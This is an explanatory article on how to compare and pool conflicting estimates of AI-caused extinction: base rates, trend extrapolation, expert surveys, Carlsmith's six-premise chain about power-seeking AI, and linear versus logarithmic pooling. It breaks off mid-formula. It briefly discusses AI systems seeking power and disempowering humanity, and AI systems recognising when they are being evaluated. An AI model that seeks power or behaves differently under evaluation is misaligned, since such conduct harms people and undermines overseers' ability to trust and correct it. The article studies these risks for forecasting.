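# Combining conflicting estimates of AI risk from outside-view and inside-view methods

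## The conflicting estimates and the terms needed to compare them

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe come from very different kinds of reasoning. One forecaster looks at how often comparable disasters have happened, another polls specialists, and a third describes how the disaster would unfold and assigns a probability to each step. Their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who has to act on them, such as a government deciding how strict its safety rules should be, needs either a way to combine them or a good reason to keep them separate.

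Specialists and superforecasters disagreed about AI risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group persuaded the other to change its forecasts much.

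Individuals' estimates vary even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of these estimates, which are usually called "p(doom)". The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a figure below 0.01% in 2024 and now says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who produces such a number is making a wild guess. That is a good reason not to trust the second digit of any of these figures, but it hardly accounts for a gap between 0.01% and 99.99%.

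That gap comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people answering different questions. Telling the two apart requires a few definitions.

### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a probability of 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, or 1 to 19, and the log odds are ln(1/19) = −2.944. Raising e to the power of the log odds gives back the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability, which here is 0.0526/1.0526 = 0.05.

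Log odds suit small risks because they reflect ratios. Moving from 0.04% to 0.4% and moving from 50% to 50.36% are both increases of 0.36 percentage points, but in log odds the first is a step of 2.3 and the second a step of 0.014. The first move matters more to someone deciding whether a risk deserves attention.

Independent pieces of evidence also add up in log odds. The prior is the probability someone holds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 4 moves someone at 5% from odds of 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. In log odds, the same update is −2.944 + 1.386 = −1.558. A second, independent piece of evidence would add the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio.

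### Outside view and inside view

The distinction between outside and inside views comes from the psychology of planning. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divided what a forecaster knows into singular data, which describe the case at hand, and distributional data, which describe how similar cases turned out. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular data, and the sales of other novels are distributional data. People rely heavily on singular data even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky called this habit an "internal approach" and recommended an "external approach" instead, in which the planner asks how long similar projects usually take without trying to foresee how this one might go wrong.

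In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox had already known this when he wrote his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke that should not count as evidence for forecasting from past cases. He claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases gives a forecaster a rough estimate, which should then be adjusted for the details of the case at hand. In *Timid Choices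 and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo traced overly optimistic forecasts to an "inside view" that anchors on plans and scenarios.

An outside view is an estimate based on how often similar things have happened, or on how a measured trend has run, without modeling the particular case. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that frequency, which is called the base rate. An inside view is an estimate based on the causes and steps at work in the particular case. People now use these terms for other contrasts too, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* and LessWrong's entry *inside outside view* note, but the narrow sense is the useful one for combining estimates. In that sense, another person's expert opinion is not automatically an outside view, since the expert may have reasoned entirely from mechanisms.

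The outside view is also a different concept from the prior. As Kahneman and Tversky point out, data are distributional because of their content, whereas a probability is a prior because it came first. A person can start from an inside view and learn the base rate afterwards. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data, because the outcomes lie in the distant future. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases, so every reference class for it is an analogy.

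The main methods fit these terms fairly well. Trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series beyond its last data point, is an outside view. An expert survey collects probabilities from many people, each of whom may mix outside and inside views, and usually reports the median. A mechanistic threat model splits an account of how harm would come about into steps and gives each a probability, so it is an inside view with explicit reasoning.

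### Whether the estimates answer the same question

Two estimates must concern the same event, by the same date and under the same conditions, before anyone pools them, because otherwise their average is not the probability of any particular event.

The first term to define is the event being forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Permanent rule by an unremovable totalitarian regime would be another, even if humanity survived. The tournament organizers defined "extinction" as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of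 extinction from AI by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also concerns deaths of more than 10% of the world population, so its results should not be averaged with extinction forecasts.

Comparisons often mix estimates of different events or time periods. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. The blog essay *The Extinction Tournament* cites this as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100 and calls it 16 times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord was estimating the risk that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed, which is broader than extinction, and his end date is 2120. Hadshar says that the two figures are not directly comparable. Yet one of Hadshar's tables puts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about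 14% beside forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Carlsmith's estimate has a much lower threshold, since according to a footnote it covers AI systems seeking power in ways that do, for instance, more than $1 trillion of damage.

People can mean very different things by "catastrophic". Scribner reproduces a chart of expert estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, whose highest category is 21.5%. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Opinion has shifted since 2022, but a sixtyfold gap over a similar period suggests that the newer respondents had much milder events in mind.

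Dates matter about as much. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold range. One of the most quoted questions in the field, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, has no date. Respondents gave their probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. That median may combine answers about the risk by 2050 with answers about the risk by 2500.

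| Source of the estimate | Probability | Event | By | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 | 2100 | none |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 | 2100 | none |
| Carlsmith | 5% | existential catastrophe | 2070 | none |
| Ord, AI only | 10% | existential catastrophe | 2120 | none |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | none |

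An event cannot become less probable when it is defined more broadly or given a later deadline, and this rule helps separate real conflicts between estimates from apparent ones. One person could accept both Ord's 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% by holding that most of the danger lies in outcomes that leave people alive. The estimate in McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, cannot be reconciled with the superforecasters' forecasts in this way. The researcher gave over 10% for the death of every human within a decade, while the superforecasters gave 0.03% for a broader event with a later deadline of 2050. These estimates differ more than three hundredfold, and differences in definition cannot explain the gap, though the superforecasters answered four years earlier and might not give 0.03% today.

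Estimates also differ when people are asked nearly the same question. The organizers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. They attribute the difference from the survey's 5% partly to who chose to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) bases its figure on 241 AI models' answers to the survey question.

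The format of the answer can also affect the estimate. In a survey of the general public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader pointed this out in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it was smaller among the tournament's participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That guess is plausible but untested in the exchange, and even a much smaller effect would matter.

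Conditions are the easiest thing to overlook. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at 50% on the assumption that someone creates artificial superintelligence. Averaging that figure directly with unconditional ones amounts to treating superintelligence as certain. The conversion needs a second number, the probability of the condition:

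P(extinction) = P(extinction | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(extinction | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

Here the vertical bar means "given", and AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the tournament organizers defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 given AGI by 2070. The same group's unconditional median was 0.225%. If AI poses almost no extinction risk without AGI, the two answers imply about a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. (This is rough, since medians from separate questions need not fit together.)

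That chance now looks low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, with 2047 as the median arrival year if it arrives. This implies a 40% chance of arrival by 2047, and so between 40% and 80% by 2070. Using 60%, the conversion gives 1% × 0.60 = 0.6%, more than twice the group's unconditional answer from 2022.

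Even this result is probably a little high as an estimate of what the superforecasters would say about AI. The 2026 milestone is easier to reach than AGI as the tournament organizers defined it. The follow-up question was about the probability of human extinction from any cause, so the 1% includes nuclear war and other risks besides AI. The 1% also dates from 2022, and four years of AI progress may have changed the superforecasters' estimate in either direction.

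### Three invented estimates

Suppose three estimates have passed all these checks. Each is an unconditional probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A reference class gives 0.4%, an expert survey 5%, and a mechanistic threat model 20%. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic of combining them easy to follow.

| Method | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −5.517 |
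| Expert survey | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.944 |
| Threat model | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.386 |

The simple average of the probabilities is (0.4 + 5 + 20)/3 = 8.5%. The median is 5%. The logarithmic pool averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability. The average log odds are (−5.517 − 2.944 − 1.386)/3 = −3.282, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 26.6, or 3.6%. These three ordinary ways of summarizing the same numbers differ by a factor of more than two.

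## What base rates, trends and threat models each measure

In practice, each of the three invented estimates would summarize many smaller numbers, and whoever produced it would have to choose how to summarize them. The effect of this choice is easiest to see in surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer about extinction was more than three times the median. People who work with base rates and threat models face the same choice, though it usually gets less attention, and their results can differ much more depending on what they choose.

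### Base rates for an event with no precedent

Any base rate for the harm that superhuman AI might do has to come from something else. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects candidate reference classes from biology, technology and the study of natural disasters. The table gives four of them, and every figure is for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What the figures estimate | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
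|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | chance that such an invention ends humanity | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

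Both means give more weight to the entries that Freitas-Groff found more relevant. The geometric mean, which is the same as the logarithmic pool, is usually lower than the arithmetic mean for small risks because it averages ratios, so tiny entries reduce it sharply. The arithmetic mean is almost 13 times the geometric mean for new species and 35 times for product defects. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.032%.

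The species class shows why such ranges are so wide. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, so the entry is 50% if humans are the only relevant newcomer. Freitas-Groff also considered the great apes, which the document counts as eight species. Only humans caused extinctions, so the average falls to 6.25%. Averaging over all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.11%. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead of species raises the human figure to 67%. Freitas-Groff kept all these entries and added invasive mammals, since each predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

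Speed matters too, because humans took thousands of years to cause those extinctions. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to superhuman AI changing the world at the pace of a biological species, in which case almost nothing would happen in fifty years, and some to it moving as fast as its computing power allows, in which case all of the damage would occur within that period.

Some choices that affect a base rate have nothing to do with AI. The known threats include the collapse of the vacuum of space, with an upper bound of 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ per year. Using that figure as given would bring the geometric mean of the class close to zero. Freitas-Groff's summary lists the lowest value as zero and replaces zeros with the next-smallest entry, and the 0.000365% in the table depends on that replacement.

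The document is presented as rough, and it contains inconsistencies. A later part gives both 8.24% and 0.907% for what looks like the same species measure. In another class, based on incidents with current AI systems, the geometric mean (0.139%) is higher than the stated maximum (0.104%), which is impossible. That maximum is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the one for ten years.

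The figures also can't be compared directly with other estimates. They assume that superhuman AGI exists and cover its first fifty years, although the summary describes them as risks "by 2070". An unconditional estimate would have to include the chance that such a system arrives. The figures also cover only extinction. Freitas-Groff used the same approach to estimate the share of humanity's resources that AGI would end up controlling, and got averages between 16% and 26%. Existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two sets of figures.

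A choice within one method, such as which mean to use, can change the pooled result a great deal. If the invented 0.4% is the geometric mean of a class as spread out as the species class, the arithmetic mean of that class would be about 5.1%. Using 5.1% instead raises the simple average of the three estimates from 8.5% to 10.0%, and the logarithmic pool from 3.6% to 8.2%.

### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

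No past invention has wiped out humanity, so dividing the number of extinctions by the number of inventions gives an estimated risk of exactly zero. The record is too short to justify that estimate.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession as a way around this. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the estimate for the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If there have been no successes so far, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1).

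Freitas-Groff used a variant of this rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, giving 0.5/(n + 1). The results of 0.61% and 6.33% correspond to about 81 separate inventions and about seven broad categories of invention, so the tenfold range comes from how finely one divides inventions. Laplace's version would nearly double both figures, to 1.2% and 11%. The record rules out very little. If each category had a 48.7% chance of ending humanity, seven in a row would still pass harmlessly about 1% of the time.

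*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to the arrival of AGI. Here AGI means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. If each year since then counts as one trial, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 16/(65 + 16 + 1), or about 20%, that AGI arrives in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

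Davidson considers this too high because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any trials have taken place. Epoch AI points out that people at the Dartmouth conference who followed the rule would have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. Counting each day as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised that to 99.97%. In the online discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, one participant also blames the 50% starting point for the high estimate, and adds that even in some of the best examples of rapid technological progress, a milestone took more than 50 years on average.

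To fix this, Davidson bases the first-year probability on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, which makes the prior "semi-informative". In Davidson's preferred setting of one "virtual success", an input that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, a first-year probability of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n failed years. The chance of success within the next k years is then k/(X + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2.

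| First-year probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.5% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |

Epoch AI's summary lists 4% as the first-year probability itself, but 4% is the output for 2036 and the input is 1/300.

Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson counted trials by growth in the total amount of AI research done, which gives a central estimate of 8%, and by growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, which gives 15%. The final figure of 8% combines all of these and includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The forecast was designed to exclude opinions about how AI works, but it still depends on opinions about the weights, which Davidson set by intuition. Davidson found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

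The method does not count progress short of AGI. If the six years that have since passed count as six more failures, the calendar-year version gives 10/(300 + 71 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%, for AGI by the end of 2036. By contrast, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted toward earlier dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Davidson offered the prior as a starting point to revise with further evidence, and that evidence should now carry much more weight than the prior.

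### The reference-class problem

The reference-class problem is that any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no general rule picks the right one. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman guessed that Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in the method, would recommend looking at several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder. The classes for AI don't agree, since the arithmetic mean for new species is more than a thousand times the mean for known extinction threats.

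In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) drew the stronger conclusion that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He argued that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable with one another and with the new one, and that AI has none. In his view, people instead offer analogies, often chosen after they have settled on a conclusion. Hanson (2005) replied that forecasters can make useful comparisons without such close matches. He proposed a reference class of cases in which someone predicted an event and called it unprecedented.

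Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson had grouped AI with a few great accelerations in history. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy most recently about every 15 years. He extrapolated from these rates to a next phase in which the economy doubles every week or two. Another writer grouped AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which that writer says have never come true. Yudkowsky would group it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which he takes to show that forecasts of business as usual fail badly. After the event, people will be able to say that whichever class matched the outcome was the right one.

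Yudkowsky accepts the experiments behind the outside view. In one, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Asking about last time works there because the next essay resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky argues that this success does not carry over to a handful of very different events spread across hundreds of millions of years. Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the real issue is how well tested a forecaster's abstractions are. By that standard, the concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improvement" in Yudkowsky's own argument need a track record as much as "growth phase" does.

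In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view". Kokotajlo had heard people use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive corrections of bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class and that the rest relied on the good reputation of reference classes, and recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method. Some readers disagreed, including one commenter who kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. The commenter didn't think the terms implied that the first is better.

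In reply to the tennis objection, Freitas-Groff argued that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread across them gives an idea of the reasonable range. Freitas-Groff added that comparing classes shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low figure. For example, the more a person relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

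That last point holds up well, but the argument from the spread is weaker because the spread depends on what the collector happened to include. Adding ten more kinds of cosmic accident would lower both means without adding any information about AI. The range of base rates is best read as a list of assumptions, each with its own number, and a forecaster who reports one figure, such as 0.4%, should say which assumption produced it.

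### Whether a trend is an outside or an inside view

Extrapolating a trend seems to avoid this difficulty, because the past values of a measured series are the same kind of thing as the next value. The best-known series in AI, from the research group METR, tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI systems can complete. Sarma and colleagues treat trend extrapolation as a separate method, alongside surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they list measures of task length among the indicators worth tracking closely.

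Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems can now complete eight-hour tasks and that this length doubles every six months. A 2,000-hour task, roughly a working year, is 250 times as long. That is about eight doublings, so the trend would reach it in about four years. This extrapolation is the part of such a forecast that comes from the data, and it is an outside view.

But the forecaster also chose the threshold. If month-long tasks are enough to change the world, the date is only about two years away. The forecaster assumed a constant doubling time, too. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, year-long tasks arrive in under three years, and the projected length becomes infinite within five. Both curves can fit a short, somewhat noisy series, so the choice between them depends on beliefs about why the tasks are getting longer. The series also doesn't measure catastrophe,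 so the claim that systems able to do year-long tasks would be dangerous needs a separate argument.

Kokotajlo's lists reflect this. The list of things people call outside views includes trend extrapolation, while the list of inside views includes trend extrapolation with an argument for following that particular trend. Both lists include a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need and then projects when someone could afford it. Epoch AI calls Cotra's model an inside view, whereas *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls it an outside view. The practical solution is to split the forecast, treating the measured growth rate as an outside view and the choice of series, curve and threshold as an inside view. The track record of trend extrapolation, which a later section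 covers, applies mainly to the measured growth rate.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The most widely discussed mechanistic threat model for AI is Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, the source of the 5% estimate for 2070. Carlsmith gives each of its six premises a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares the two sets. The table also shows the running product, the chance that a premise and all those above it are true.

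| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building useful ones that do | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
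| Some of them seek power with high impact, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| They disempower all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely that people will have strong reasons to build such systems and serious trouble making them safe. All of the disagreement in the other direction comes afterwards. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%. (Carlsmith sees the last premise as largely a question of ethics, but without it the two final products would still differ tenfold.)

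This breakdown also shows which new evidence would change the estimate most. Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did when Carlsmith wrote, which is a reason to raise the probability of the first premise. But raising it from 65% to 90% increases the total only from 5.1% to 7.1%. Evidence about whether people could stop a system that had already caused great damage would change the total much more.

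Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for each step gives 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. The medians of separate steps need not multiply to the median of the whole. Suppose three forecasters estimate two steps. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. When forecasters agree that an argument probably fails but disagree about which step fails, multiplying the step medians can make the whole argument look less likely than most of them believe. It is unclear whether this explains the gap between 0.2% and 1%, since people's direct estimates for a whole argument may also differ from the product of their own estimates for each step.

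Other groups got different totals from the same chain of premises. Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the median implied by their answers as 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. A few reviewers gave no figures because they did not accept the breakdown into six premises.

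The same project built Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, in which users can also enter reference-class arguments and set how much each side counts. A weight of 3 makes Carlsmith's argument count three times as much as the outside views. The model includes no method for finding the right weight.

### How multiplying steps can mislead

A chain of premises covers one route to disaster. Carlsmith's 5% estimate, for example, leaves out people who deliberately use AI to build weapons. If a second, independent route carried another 5% risk, the total would be 9.75%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop of 22 specialists and concluded that many current methods may produce lower bounds because modelers can cover only a few of the possible scenarios.

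Treating the steps as independent also tends to lower the estimate. Suppose a disaster needs three steps. If future AI systems turn out to be very capable, each step has an 80% chance, and otherwise each has a 20% chance. Both cases are equally likely. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives a 12.5% chance of disaster. The correct figure is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection, yet most threat models assume that such parameters are independent. Fixing this takes a lot of work, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parameters has 45.

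Some critics suspect forecasters of a bias they call the multi-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's survey of the superforecasters described two forms of it. People may fail to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, and they may avoid probabilities close to 100% even where these are justified. Small amounts of caution accumulate, so six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%. The survey therefore asked the superforecasters whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly, which is an easy check that any threat model could include.

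Other errors push the estimate up. A detailed story can seem more probable because it is easy to picture. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, one group planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only named a date, and expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. These were forecasts about people's own plans, so the experiment is only suggestive for stories about AI, but a threat model is also a detailed story that its author has spent a long time picturing.

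A risk model that leaves out defenders' responses will also overstate the danger, unless attackers improve faster than defenders do. According to Jackson and colleagues, most risk models are snapshots of a likely line of attack against a fixed set of defenses. They omit both attackers' improvements and the ways real defenders repair weaknesses and respond during an attack.

Nobody knows how these errors balance in any given case, so a reader has no general reason to adjust a threat model's 20% estimate up or down. The reader needs to check whether each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, which routes to disaster the model leaves out, and who would be trying to stop the disaster.

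### Where the risk models of 2025 and 2026 get their numbers

Carlsmith chose his probabilities by judgment, whereas newer quantitative risk models are meant to tie each number to evidence. The most fully described approach is in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI. It calculates risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the resulting harm.

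For cyberattacks, their main test case, this means estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage in dollars. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they ask experts how much the numbers would change if an AI system reached a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. The experts answer through a process adapted from the Delphi method, which collects expert judgments in rounds. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the total risk for each draw, which produces a spread of possible losses.

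Murray and colleagues contrast this with the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues, who use coarse bands, each about an order of magnitude wide. Wisakanto's group calculates the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

Such models draw on experiments, incident records and expert judgment, and Jackson and colleagues find problems with all three. Benchmarks can show that an ability exists, but give little indication of how often anyone will use it to do harm. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records rarely show whether AI was involved. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive. Modelers rely on expert judgment largely because the measurements they need don't exist.

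Some modelers have begun to use language models as extra experts. Murray and colleagues do so after comparing the language models' answers with those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues call the early results promising because the language models' estimates can correlate strongly with the human experts', but correlation doesn't show that either set is correct. They also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems, a problem that may become more serious as the systems get better at recognizing when someone is evaluating them.

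These models don't yet give a probability of extinction to compare with 0.4% and 5%. The cyber models estimate annual damage in dollars. Jackson and colleagues say that the possible scenarios for loss of control over AI are especially hard to list because of the lack of past cases. Researchers also can't check a model of a catastrophe that has never happened against real outcomes. The closest substitute is to test whether a small change in an input causes a very large change in the result, and in some cases it does.

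Simulation also raises the choice between mean and median again. Suppose a disaster needs three independent steps and the modeler considers 1%, 10% and 50% equally plausible for each. The 27 possible combinations give a mean probability of 0.84% and a median of 0.05%, a 17-fold difference that is larger than the one in Freitas-Groff's species class. Reporting the whole spread, as Murray and colleagues do, shows that difference, but anyone who needs a single percentage still has to choose an average.

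## Linear and logarithmic pooling

The two most studied ways of averaging probabilities, by far, are the simple average, also called the linear pool, and the logarithmic pool. For the invented estimates of 0.4%, 5% and 20%, the linear pool gave 8.5% and the logarithmic pool gave 3.6%. Choosing between them is hard because each has attractive mathematical properties that the other lacks, and no reasonable rule has all of them.

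### The two formulas

Both rules give each source a weight, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the source counts. The weights add up to 1. If the sources give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for a yes-or-no event and have weights w₁ to wₙ, these formulas give the pooled probability p:

Linear pool: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Logarithmic pool: ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

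With three equal weights, the formulas give the same 8.5% and 3.6% as before. The 3.6% can be checked without logarithms, because averaging three log odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the cube root. The odds are 1/249, 1/19 and 1/4. Their product is 1/18,924, and its cube root is 1/26.65. Odds of 1 to 26.65 correspond to a probability of 1/27.65, or 3.6%.

Someone who trusts the reference class as much as the other two sources together would give it a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. Both results are then lower than with equal weights, at 6.45% for the linear pool and 2.1% for the logarithmic pool.

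When there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool averages the probabilities of each outcome in turn, and the results automatically add up to 100%. The logarithmic pool needs an extra step. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of each outcome j, then multiplies all the results by the same constant c so that they add up to 100%:

p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

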